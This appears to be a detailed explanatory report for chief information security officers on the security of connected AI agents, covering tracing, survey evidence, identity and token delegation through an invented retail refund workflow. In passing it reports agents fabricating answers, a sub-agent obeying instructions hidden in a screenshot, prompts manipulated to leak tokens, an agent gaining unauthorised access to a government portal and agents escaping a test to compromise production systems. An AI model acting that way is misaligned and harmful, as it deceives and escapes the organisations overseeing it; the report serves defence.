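# Security challenges for chief information security officers deploying connected AI agents

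## Chief information security officers, AI agents and the connections between them

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's information and computer systems. The CISO's department writes the security rules, manages who can log in to what, watches for intrusions, leads the response to them and checks the security of suppliers. The CISO usually has to explain a serious incident to the board, and often to a regulator.

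Security staff traditionally try to protect three properties of information and systems. Confidentiality means only people entitled to information can read it. Integrity means records and transactions are correct and nobody has altered them without authority. Availability means systems work when people need them. For an online shop, a leaked home address is a failure of confidentiality, a refund for a supposedly missing parcel that did arrive is a failure of integrity, and a payment system that stops responding is a failure of availability.

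AI agents, language models with software that lets them act on other systems, put the same three properties at risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a 2026 guide written with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, advises organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks, so they face many of the usual threats. The guide also warns that agents' autonomy can amplify conventional weaknesses.

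The CISO rarely decides whether a company adopts agents. A finance department can buy software with an agent inside it, a developer can install a coding agent, and a supplier can switch one on in a product the company already uses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, notes that suppliers are building agents into everyday productivity tools, which puts the technology in the hands of non-technical staff by default.

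Responsibility for AI systems is often unclear. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports a Cisco survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff, in which 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring and 42% said their main challenge in observing AI was that a different team was responsible for it. Rallies' *IBM Study* summarises a survey of 2,000 technology executives in early 2026, in which two thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers said they answer for AI systems they do not fully control, and 70% of respondents said internal teams deploy technology faster than IT can monitor it. Cisco and IBM both sell products for this problem, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The problem is still plausible, and it is hard for a CISO to avoid because CISOs typically control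 access and monitoring but not what other departments buy.

### What an agent is

A system is an agent if it works in a loop. As Reid and colleagues describe it, the model plans how to make progress on a task, the surrounding software acts by running a tool, and the model observes the result, which the software has added to its input. The loop repeats until the task is finished or a limit stops it. A tool here means any program, database or service that the agent can call. "Plan" means producing output that would count as planning if a person had written it, and does not imply human-like understanding.

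Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the additional software that supplies particular tools or memory. A language model on its own only produces text. The harness turns that text into actions, so it is one place where a company can insert an approval step or block a call.

A simple chatbot takes a question and returns text, which a person then uses or ignores. Many products sold as chatbots now also call tools in a loop, which makes them agents.

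A fixed automation script acts on other systems by following steps a programmer wrote in advance, and it tends to break when a screen or form changes. deVadoss (2026), in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents*, distinguishes agents from ordinary services by the input they accept. An ordinary service takes a procedure call, such as "refund order 4417", while an agent takes an objective, such as "resolve this complaint", and the model selects the steps. Two similar complaints may therefore lead to different sequences of actions, which makes the system harder to test and write rules for.

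A service account is an identity that software, rather than a person, uses to log in. A nightly backup job has one, and an agent often works through one too. The backup job's permissions closely match its behaviour, because all it does is copy files every night. An agent's permissions show only what it could do, which can be very different from what it does. Dataconomy reports that security experts treat agents as a separate case because agents act with delegated authority, chain actions across systems, and accumulate permissions as the company adds integrations.

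Agents also differ a good deal in how much they may do alone. deVadoss proposes five levels:

- L0: retrieve or summarise information, and change nothing.
- L1: draft something that a person then carries out.
- L2: prepare an action that a person approves.
- L3: carry out reversible or low-risk actions within set limits.
- L4: carry out high-impact work, with explicit acceptance of the risk and continuous monitoring.

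This is more useful to a CISO than approving or rejecting all agents, because one agent can be at L3 for small sums and L2 for large ones.

### Four kinds of connection

An agent's connections give it most of its ability to do work and to cause harm. The most common connection runs from an agent to a tool. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that Anthropic published in 2024, replaces many of those connectors. A company puts a small program, called an MCP server, in front of a database or service. The agent's software requests a list of tools from the server and adds it to the model's input. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. When the model's output names a tool, the software sends the call to the server, which runs it and returns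 the result. deVadoss points out that MCP does not by itself settle authorisation, data classification or accountability. A company can therefore follow the standard fully and still give an agent too much access.

Agents also connect to other agents. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is meant to let agents from different vendors exchange messages. Reid and colleagues define a link more broadly, as any channel through which one agent affects another, including files that both can read and write. The broader definition is the right one for security because two employees' assistants that edit the same calendar can affect each other, even though nobody designed a connection and no message passes between them.

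Some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of their task, which the Australian Signals Directorate's guide calls spawning. Coding agents already do this, splitting a job among several sub-agents that run in parallel. Each sub-agent has its own context and may exist for only a few minutes, so a monthly inventory of agents would miss it.

The remaining kind of agent comes as part of purchased software. A company can rent a ready-made agent even if no one on its staff could build one, and sometimes the supplier's engineers integrate it with the company's systems. The company decides what the agent may access, while the supplier typically chooses the model, writes much of the agent's instructions and ships the updates.

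How far a company can govern these connections depends on who runs the other end. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under agreed rules. In open environments, an agent deals with counterparties under no common authority, and it is sensible to distrust them by default.

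### The refund workflow

An invented example will serve from here on. An online retailer that sells across the European Union uses four agents to handle refunds. A typical case runs as follows:

1. A customer writes that a €60 parcel never came, and attaches a screenshot.
2. The support agent reads the message. It starts a sub-agent to extract the text from the screenshot.
3. The support agent sends a query to the records agent, which looks up the order, the address and any earlier refunds.
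4. The support agent sends the order number and postcode to the delivery supplier's agent, which checks the supplier's tracking data and replies in ordinary language that the parcel is lost.
5. The support agent delegates the refund to the billing agent, passing on the order number, the amount and a one-line reason.
6. The billing agent pays €60 back to the customer's original card.
7. The records agent adds a note to the customer's record, and the support agent writes to the customer.

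| Agent | Who provides it | Data it reads | Tools it calls | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Software supplier; the customer-service department switched it on | Customers' messages and attachments; refund policy | Customer inbox; sub-agents; the other three agents | Read and answer messages; request lookups and refunds |
| Records agent | Retailer's IT department | Names, addresses, orders, past refunds | Customer database, through an MCP server | Read any customer's record; add notes |
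| Billing agent | Retailer's finance department | Order number, amount, reason, payment reference | Payment system, through an MCP server | Refund up to €100 to the original card; prepare larger refunds for an employee to approve |
| Delivery supplier's agent | Delivery supplier | Order number and postcode; supplier's tracking data | Supplier's tracking system | Answer delivery questions; no access to the retailer's systems |

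The retailer pays a refund only for a lost or returned parcel, and only once per order. An employee must approve any refund above €100. The delivery supplier may receive no customer data beyond the order number and postcode. The payment system's MCP server enforces the €100 limit on each payment; the other rules exist only in the agents' written instructions.

This small process includes all four kinds of connection and all three of the cases that Reid and colleagues describe. The retailer governs its records and billing agents outright and deals with the delivery supplier's agent under a contract. The customer's message may also come from an agent, since consumers have begun to use their own assistants to contact companies' service desks.

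The example is invented but plausible. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guide, an agent that sorts support tickets works alongside billing and refund agents, and an attacker reaches the money through a badly vetted scheduling component. The guide also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a workflow that reads home addresses and moves money.

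### How widely companies use agents

Many companies have gone further than the agencies recommend. EY (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders with Oxford Economics and published the results in December. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 83% used agents for lower-risk internal work and 60% for customer-facing tasks. Agents could start financial transactions at 21% of the organisations and sign and execute contracts at 19%, and 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. Letting a billing agent pay refunds on its own is therefore a minority practice, but not a rare one. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reported in November on a separate survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI can act on its own.

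Estimates of how many companies use AI agents vary with who is surveyed and what counts as use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The outsourcing company Genpact got a much higher figure by asking about agents "in production". In its survey, 79% of respondents said they had them, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026), but only 20% said they used agents broadly and consistently across functions.

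Official statistics cover ordinary firms as well as large ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Agents are one kind of AI, so at most 18% of firms used them in business functions that winter, although they are common in large companies. In Britain, the ONS, the national statistics office, found that AI use among businesses with ten or more employees almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* gives the figures as 12% and 35%, with adopters using an average of only 1.6 AI tools.

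There is less evidence on connected agents, and it conflicts. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, concluded that in mid-2026 companies rarely set out to make agents work together. Customer-facing systems that did combine agents mostly passed a query from one to the next, with one active at a time. The researchers had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. By contrast, Greenberg, in *AI Agents Are Transforming Enterprise AI Adoption*, reported a sharp acceleration in multi-agent use, based on data the software company Databricks collected on usage at more than 20,000 organisations. And 48% of the 1,667 executives in an IBM survey said their agents act across workflows, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment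 Decisions* (2026).

These findings may contradict each other less than they seem to. A single agent can act across workflows by calling several tools, and a system that splits one job among its own workers could count as multi-agent use on Databricks' platform. Neither is the same as a finance department's agent taking requests from a supplier's agent, so the refund workflow is probably somewhat ahead of what most companies ran in mid-2026. IT departments do expect communication between agents to become the norm, according to Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?*, which reported on a survey of 1,050 IT decision-makers by Deloitte and Salesforce, which sells agents. In the same survey, 86% expected agents to add complexity.

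### The four difficulties

The CISO of the invented retailer has four problems. First, the agents' actions are hard to trace, because the record of one refund is split across purchased software, two internal departments and a supplier. Geller (2026) reported in *Companies’ AI strategies don’t account for their agentic tools* that many companies are not sure they could detect an unauthorised agent. Second, the risk is hard to judge, because four agents that each work correctly when tested alone can still break one of the retailer's rules together. Third, compliance is hard, because legal duties can fall on the retailer even where another company built or runs the agent. Fourth, when buying help, the CISO must choose between established security vendors, whose main products predate agents, and specialist vendors, whose products were made for agents but often have a short track record.

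## What it takes to see an agent workflow

Vendors sell "visibility" into AI agents as if it were one thing. It is at least four, and a company can have some of them without the others:

- Inventory: which agents exist, counting sub-agents and agents inside purchased software.
- Reach: what each agent could do with the tools and permissions it has.
- Trace: what each agent did in one run, in order, including messages, tool calls, results and changes.
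- Attribution: for whom each agent acted, meaning the person or agent whose request led to the action.

The retailer's list of four agents, with their tools and permissions, covers inventory and reach. If order 4417 received two refunds, the list would not show why. The CISO needs a trace to see how the second payment happened, and attribution to see whether the customer or an employee testing the support agent requested it. Conversely, the payment system may have a complete record of refunds while nobody in security knows that the marketing department has built a fifth agent to send goodwill payments.

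Visibility in this sense requires more than logging, or keeping records. A company can log everything and still be unable to answer a question about one refund because the records sit in five systems under different names. Live monitoring means that a person or program examines the records while the work is going on and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Many companies monitor their agents only periodically, including 59% of organisations in *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey report from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit.

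Explaining a model's reasoning is harder than seeing what the agent did. A model can generate an explanation for choosing a step, but that explanation may not match the computation that produced the choice. The CISO often doesn't need one to establish that something went wrong. Two payment records for one order prove that the retailer broke its one-refund rule, regardless of how the model reached its decision. The explanation matters more later, when someone has to prevent the same error from happening again.

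### Where the records come from

The retailer has to draw its records from several systems, and each has a blind spot.

| Source | What it usually records | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system, which handles logins | Accounts, their permissions, login times | Agents working through an employee's account |
| Gateway, a checkpoint for tool calls | Each call, its inputs and its result | Calls that take another route |
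| Employees' devices | Agents installed on laptops | Agents running on a supplier's servers |
| The tools themselves | Payments, edits and other changes | Why the change happened, and often which agent made it |
| Suppliers' logs | What the supplier's agents read, sent and called | Anything the supplier does not record or share |

Joining these records requires a shared identifier. The first program that handles the customer's message generates a random trace identifier. Each operation produces a record called a span, which contains the trace identifier, the span's own identifier, the operation's start and end times, and the span identifier of the operation that started it. When an agent calls another agent or a tool, its software sends the trace identifier and its own span identifier with the call, and the receiving software copies both into its records. A program can then collect every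 span with the same trace identifier and arrange them into a tree.

The participants only need to pass the identifier on, not share a database. If one drops it, the next program starts a new trace, and an investigator has to match the two traces by hand.

### Standards for agent records

The most widely shared vocabulary for such records comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring products accept. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines separate operations for creating an agent, invoking an agent and executing a tool. It has fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation, the model and the amount of text processed. It also distinguishes agents that run remotely from those that run inside the calling program.

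The operation and the AI provider are the only fields that are mandatory in every case. Software should also supply the agent and conversation identifiers when they apply or are available. Recording messages is optional, and developers have to switch it on. A trace that follows the convention could therefore show that the support agent invoked the delivery supplier's agent at 10:02 and waited one second, without containing the words "parcel lost". None of the mandatory fields identifies the customer or employee behind the request, so a company that adopts the standard may still be unable to tell who made it.

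Leaving out the messages also makes it harder to catch a model inventing an answer, because a checker has nothing to compare with the source data. This may partly explain a gap in Cisco's survey of IT operations and engineering staff, published as Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026). *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 85% of respondents called it important to see hallucinations, but only 58% said they were effective at it, and 56% could not measure things like the quality of a model's responses.

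A finalised amendment to the Model Context Protocol specifies how tool calls carry the identifier. Software puts it in a metadata field of the message, under the key "traceparent", in a format that web services already use. The amendment does not require anyone to send the identifier. It also covers "baggage", extra information that can travel with the trace. A developer who puts a customer's email address in the baggage could accidentally send it to outside companies. In the refund workflow, this would break the rule about what the delivery supplier may receive.

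Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, already adds the trace identifier to outgoing MCP calls so that the server's records can join the caller's trace. With version 1.x of the MCP library, the server side works only for servers in the same process and depends on patching the library's private code. Version 2.x passes the identifier on natively, so the library version can determine whether the two programs produce one trace or two.

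The agent conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, noted in May that OpenTelemetry still labelled them as in development and had published no date for a stable version. An earlier release replaced the field for the AI system with one for the provider, and a change like that can silently disable alerts that use the old name. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page now directs readers to a separate repository for generative AI, which TrueFoundry, another vendor, also describes as in development. A company can reasonably adopt the conventions now if it records which version each agent uses.

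### One refund, with and without the suppliers' records

In a complete trace, the €60 refund for order 4417 looks like this. All nine records carry the same trace identifier.

| Step | Started by | Time | Agent | Action | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 10:02:11 | Support agent | Receives the customer's message and screenshot | Software supplier |
| 2 | 1 | 10:02:12 | Sub-agent | Extracts the text from the screenshot | Software supplier |
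| 3 | 1 | 10:02:15 | Records agent | Reads the order: €60, no earlier refund | Retailer's IT department |
| 4 | 1 | 10:02:18 | Support agent | Sends order number and postcode; receives the reply "parcel lost" | Software supplier |
| 5 | 4 | 10:02:18 | Delivery supplier's agent | Looks up the order; the last scan was at a depot nine days ago | Delivery supplier |
| 6 | 1 | 10:02:23 | Billing agent | Receives the order number, €60 and the reason "parcel lost" | Retailer's finance department |
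| 7 | 6 | 10:02:24 | Billing agent | Pays €60 to the original card | Retailer's finance department |
| 8 | 1 | 10:02:26 | Records agent | Adds a note to the customer's record | Retailer's IT department |
| 9 | 1 | 10:02:27 | Support agent | Writes to the customer | Software supplier |

Suppose the delivery supplier does not share its records, and the parcel turns out to have arrived. The retailer loses step 5 but still has the reply in step 4, so it knows why the billing agent received the request. It cannot tell whether the tracking data was wrong, the supplier's agent looked up the wrong order, or the agent made up a plausible answer without looking anything up. Those failures need different repairs, and the retailer might also want the supplier to pay for them.

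The support agent's supplier matters even more, because that company holds four of the nine records, including the one that started everything.

| Question | Without the delivery supplier's records | Without the software supplier's records |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Did the delivery agent start any sub-agents? | Did a sub-agent read the screenshot? |
| Reach | What else can the delivery agent access? | Has the supplier given the support agent any new tools? |
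| Trace | Did the delivery agent check the tracking data? | What did the customer write, and what was in the screenshot? |
| Attribution | Under whose authority did the delivery agent search? | Did a customer ask for the refund at all? |

In both cases the payment record survives, so the retailer can prove that €60 left its account. In the second case, however, the audit trail ends at the support agent. The retailer can still link the remaining records if the support agent passed on the trace identifier. If it did not, the retailer can try matching them by order number, which works for a single refund but works badly when an agent handles a batch. This problem is easiest to fix before signing the contract, when the retailer can still ask for exportable records that include the identifier.

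### What breaks the chain

Shared credentials are the most obvious obstacle to seeing what an agent did. An API key is a secret string that a program sends to prove it may use a service. If the billing agent, a nightly script and an employee's experiment all use the same key, the payment system's log lists all their actions under one name. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), 21% of organisations governed agents' access through shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions.

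Borrowed credentials cause a similar problem. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, describes agents that employees build inside project trackers and customer databases. Many use their creator's access, so the logs show the employee's name for both the employee's actions and the agent's. The agent may also keep that access when its creator changes jobs. In a survey by Arkose, which sells fraud prevention, only 26% of respondents were very confident they could prove whether an agent had caused an incident, according to Black Hat MEA's *AI agent incidents*. Tokens that record each delegation can help, though they are mainly a way of managing permissions.

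Agents that suppliers host are harder to find. They don't run on company devices, and without accounts of their own they add nothing new to the identity system. Many connect through OAuth grants, permissions that an employee creates by clicking "allow" and that last until someone revokes them. Data then moves directly between two cloud services without passing through the company's gateway. In the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, as Markovic recounts, attackers stole tokens that customers had granted to an AI chat tool and used them to take data from hundreds of companies.

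Markovic's figures come from Nudge Security, which sells software for discovering such connections, and count the agents its product detected at its customers. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, about 44% had more than ten, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms. Nudge's customers are not a random sample, and the counts omit any agents the product can't detect. Still, such counts are better evidence of which agents organisations have than executives' stated confidence.

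Sub-agents can make it unclear which agent took an action. If the support agent's software doesn't give its screenshot-reading sub-agent a separate identifier, the trace attributes the sub-agent's actions to the support agent. That may be harmless when the sub-agent only extracts text, but if it follows instructions contained in the screenshot, the investigator will look for the fault in the wrong place.

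### How to read the surveys

Most of the published evidence on visibility comes from surveys, and vendors paid for nearly all of them. The four most relevant are Okta's, Splunk's, one by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) that the start-up Token Security commissioned, and one by the security company Trellix, which Pogorelec (2026) covers in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*.

| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Who answered | Finding, close to the original wording |
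|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | Identity management | 306 CISOs and other security executives in six countries | 47% are confident they can identify all AI agents in their environment |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Discovery and control of agents (Token Security) | 418 IT and security professionals, online | 82% discovered previously unknown agents in the past year |
| Splunk | Monitoring software | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries | About half say their monitoring tools were not built to watch AI |
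| Trellix | Threat detection and response | 600 CISOs at companies with over 1,000 employees | 63% lack sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools |

Each sponsor found a shortage of roughly what it sells. That doesn't make the answers false, but the sponsors' commercial interests affect which questions were in the survey and which answers were in the press release.

Okta's 47% is the share of respondents who agreed with the statement "I know where my agents are", and fewer than 30% strongly agreed. This measures CISOs' confidence, which may not match the quality of their inventories. Cybersecurity Dive reflected this distinction by reporting that 47% of companies "said they knew" all the agents on their networks. Only 14.1% of Okta's respondents, about 43 people, were American, so the finding that 12% of American security leaders feel fully aligned with their boards on AI risk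 is based on about five people.

In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of respondents reported finding unknown agents during the past year. The press release's headline says that enterprises "have" unknown agents, but an agent that someone has found is no longer unknown. A company that searches harder will find more, so a high figure could partly reflect good security work. In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility. The two shares add up to 150%, so at least half the respondents gave both answers. The Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) treats this as misplaced confidence. That is probably right for the 41% who found unknown agents several times, but some of the others may be confident because they looked.

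In the same survey, 51% of respondents said unsanctioned agents turn up in internal automation or scripting environments, 47% named platforms for language models, and 40% named purchased software with built-in automation. Employees use these places to build things quickly. An agent there can begin as a plugin or a short script, without the purchase or project approval that would normally alert the security department. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, which appears to be the survey's sign-up page, invited volunteers to answer about 29 questions in five minutes for a chance to win a gift card. That allows about ten seconds a question, so the answers may be impressions rather than checked facts.

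Splunk's respondents run and repair systems, so their answers are closer to daily practice than a CISO's might be. In *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, Pogorelec (2026) reports the finding about tools and says 14% of respondents recovered more slowly from failures after agents were introduced. Palmer, writing about the same survey, says 14% found problems harder to detect and resolve. Only the questionnaire can settle whether the 14% refers to detection or recovery.

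Trellix's 63% covers employees' use of AI tools in general, including pasting a document into a chatbot, so it is weak evidence of whether a company can trace its own billing agent. In a Bitdefender survey of over 1,200 professionals, nearly half lacked full visibility into unsanctioned AI tools and personal work accounts, according to SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches* (2026). That share is lower than Trellix's, even though one would expect more people to lack "full" visibility than "sufficient" visibility. This suggests that differences in samples and questions move these numbers by ten points or more.

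Trellix reports that 95% of companies linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year. An insider incident involves a person or system with legitimate access, a category so broad that 587 of the 600 companies in the sample had one. The 95% also counts each company once, whether an agent emailed a spreadsheet to the wrong colleague or the company lost its customer database. The average share of incidents by cause is a little more informative, with 43% coming from careless people, 29% from deliberate abuse and 28% from AI or autonomous systems. These shares still don't measure how much harm the incidents caused.

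Pogorelec mentions two serious cases. In June 2026, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government Medicare statistics portal. In July, agents escaped a controlled test and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A CISO would learn more from a careful account of either case than from the 95% figure.

Together, the surveys make it likely that many large companies lack a complete inventory of their agents. They are not precise enough to show how many companies have this problem or whether it is getting worse.

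### Does more visibility mean more security?

"You cannot govern what you cannot see" is how the Cloud Security Alliance puts the case for visibility. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. A company cannot control agents it does not know about.
2. More records let it see more of what agents do.
3. Someone notices harmful actions in the records in time.
4. Noticing a harmful action lets the company stop or reverse it.

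The slogan overstates the need for an inventory, because limits set at the tool work without a list of callers. The payment system's MCP server blocks any automatic refund above €100, whichever agent requests it, and would block one requested by marketing's unknown fifth agent too. The slogan holds better for controls that someone has to set for a particular agent, such as deciding which of its actions need approval or removing its access when the project ends. An organisation has to know an agent exists before it can retire it, and only 21% of the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

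Collecting more records does not always make an agent's work easier to see. A Splunk executive quoted in Dubie's *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability* (2026) says an agent in production emits four to five times as much monitoring data. In Splunk's survey, 57% said monitoring cost more than the infrastructure it monitored. Staff's capacity to review the data is a tighter limit than cost. OpsMatters' *Three-quarters of UK IT teams suffer outages due to missing critical alerts* (2026) reports that 13% of the 1,855 IT and engineering staff in Splunk's previous survey admitted ignoring or suppressing alerts. Extra data helps most when it connects records that departments already have. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop that calls an internal service thousands of times a minute. Engineers see a performance failure and security staff see something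 like an attack, so each group could spend a morning investigating half of the problem.

Privacy law also limits what a company may collect. Among Trellix's respondents, 46% named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, more than named any other barrier. A full trace of the refund workflow contains a customer's address, complaint and screenshot. The retailer needs a lawful reason to keep all that, apart from any duty to retain records, and attackers could steal the stored traces. It could keep times, identifiers and amounts for every refund, and the full messages only for disputed or unusual ones. Some investigations would then lack the message text needed to settle them.

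The premise about timing looks weakest for agents. CISOs surveyed by Trellix estimated that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight. Their estimates cover incidents of every kind, so agent incidents may take more or less time. If the billing agent started paying one wrongful €60 refund a minute, it would make 420 payments worth €25,200 in seven hours and 900 worth €54,000 in fifteen, each below the €100 limit. Automated auditing of traces could shorten the delay if it catches the pattern.

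Seeing an action does not stop it. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents require human approval, 24% require only a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically. Some actions are also hard to undo. The retailer may recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot take back a home address once another company's agent has read it. CISOs seem aware that visibility is not enough. In Okta's survey, roughly 80% of those who were fully confident they knew where their agents were remained highly concerned about excessive access.

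Some evidence points the other way. Okta found that 50% of companies with "advanced" governance could revoke an agent's access within minutes, compared with 26% of all companies. However, companies rated themselves, and Okta's description of the advanced level already included automated, real-time access controls, so the result partly reflects the definition. The comparison cannot separate the benefit of seeing agents from the benefit of being able to cut them off.

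The retailer could combine a record with a limit by having its payment server refuse any refund request that lacks either a verified identity for the calling agent or a trace identifier. The trace identifier alone would not be enough, because any program can make one up. With both required, marketing's unknown agent would fail at its first payment, and the CISO would learn about the agent from the failed request.

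## Whose permissions an agent uses

A verified identity lets the payment server know which agent is calling. The server still has to decide what that agent may do, and for whom. Security staff use four terms for the parts of this problem:

- Identity: the record that distinguishes one person or program from all others, such as "customer 812" or "billing agent".
- Authentication: proving that identity, for example with a password or a cryptographic key.
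- Authorisation: deciding whether that identity may do a particular thing, such as refund order 4417.
- Delegation: handing someone else a task along with some authority to do it.

If a thief signs in with a customer's password, authentication has failed. If a customer signs in with their own password but gets a refund on a neighbour's order, authentication worked but authorisation failed. If the billing agent receives a refund request from the support agent but cannot identify which customer made it, no one recorded the delegation.

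### Borrowed, separate and delegated permissions

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's account. If Lena, who works in customer service, lets an agent work through her account, it can do whatever she can, under her name. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, describes this as a common pattern and a bad idea in every context, because nobody can later prove who acted. Agents that run on an employee's laptop under the employee's account create the same problem. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent*, 52% of respondents said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems.

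A company can instead give the agent its own account, as the retailer did with its billing agent. The log then shows which agent acted. A separate account suits jobs that run without a user, such as a nightly comparison of refunds with bank statements. However, the payment system identifies only the billing agent, not whoever made the request, so anyone who can get the agent to act can use its permissions.

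In the delegated design, the agent has its own identity and also presents proof of the user it is acting for.

| Design | Payment log entry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed | "Lena refunded €60" | The agent has all of Lena's access, and the log cannot separate the two |
| Separate | "Billing agent refunded €60" | The payment system cannot take the requester's own limits into account |
| Delegated | "Billing agent refunded €60 for customer 812" | Every system in the chain has to pass on and check both identities |

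NIST recommends the delegated design, which binds each agent's credentials to the user or system that operates it. This design takes the most work because proof of that binding has to be passed along at each handoff.

### How a token passes through a chain of agents

That proof is usually a token, a short digital document that states who may do what and until when. An authorisation server issues the token and signs it so recipients can detect any alteration. OAuth is the common standard for issuing these tokens. Booth, Fisher and colleagues note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) that MCP already uses OAuth as the main way to authorise agents. An OAuth extension called token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next step.

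Each agent's software also has to authenticate itself. If it stores a password, an attacker could copy it. SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs ("workloads") their own identities, is an alternative. When the billing agent's program starts, a local service checks facts about it, such as which machine it runs on and which software image it came from. If these match an entry the retailer registered, the service issues a signed identity document that expires soon, often within an hour, and renews it automatically.

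Suppose the customer in the refund workflow has signed in to the shop's website. The tokens could then travel as follows:

1. The authorisation server issues token A, which lets the support agent act for customer 812 on that customer's orders.
2. The support agent's model produces a request for a refund. The agent's software sends the authorisation server token A, proof of the agent's own identity and a description of the permission it needs.
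3. The server checks both identities against the retailer's policy and issues token B.
4. The support agent's software sends token B to the billing agent with the request. The billing agent's software checks the signature, the expiry time and the addressee.
5. The billing agent's software cannot simply forward token B, because the payment server accepts only tokens addressed to it. It sends token B and its own SPIFFE document to the authorisation server and receives token C.
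6. The payment server checks token C and pays.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| On behalf of | Customer 812 | Customer 812 | Customer 812 |
| Acting now | Support agent | Support agent | Billing agent |
| Acted earlier | – | – | Support agent |
| Addressed to | Authorisation server | Billing agent | Payment server |
| Permits | Requests about customer 812's orders | €60 refund on order 4417 | €60 refund on order 4417, to the original card |
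| Expires after | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

The software around the model handles all the access tokens, so they never need to be in the model's input. Text in the input can end up in the model's output. In a survey described by the Cloud Security Alliance, 81% of respondents agreed that a manipulated prompt could make an agent reveal credentials or tokens.

The steps above depend on choices that the token exchange standard does not settle. It allows each new token to be narrower than the last but does not require it, so a carelessly configured server could turn token A into permission to refund anything. Under the standard, recipients must also base access decisions on the user and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The payment server can therefore log the support agent's part but should not use it to decide access. Ordinary OAuth permissions are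 coarse labels, such as "may issue refunds", and the retailer needs a further extension, Rich Authorization Requests, to put an order number and an amount in the token. NIST also points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that is meant to carry a request's context along a chain and reduce the authority at each step.

Tokens can also be stolen, and most are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. An extension called DPoP ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies the token without the key cannot use it. Short expiry times also help, though a program can do a lot of damage in five minutes.

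Many real agent chains do not carry the user's permissions through to the final service. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post from an access-control vendor, describes a single handoff as manageable with existing OAuth patterns. But when one agent calls a second, which calls a service, the service often receives only the second agent's credential, without the user's original limits.

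The delivery supplier's agent is harder still because the supplier has its own authorisation server, which will reject the retailer's tokens unless the two companies have arranged otherwise. Forwarding token B would also reveal the customer's identifier, but the supplier is allowed to receive only the order number and postcode. The retailer should therefore issue the supplier a token that identifies the retailer and the order, and keep the link to customer 812 in its own records.

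### The overlap of user, agent and task

The authorisation server needs a rule for deciding how much authority to put in each token. Treating permissions as sets of allowed actions, the rule is:

effective permission = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the actions that appear in all three sets. Customers cannot operate the payment system themselves, so the user's set here contains the actions the customer is entitled to request.

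| Request | Customer 812 may request it | Billing agent may do it | Task covers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €60 refund on order 4417, reported lost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Payment |
| €60 refund on a neighbour's order | No | Yes | No | Refusal |
| €45 refund on the customer's other lost parcel, which the message did not mention | Yes | Yes | No | Refusal until the customer asks |
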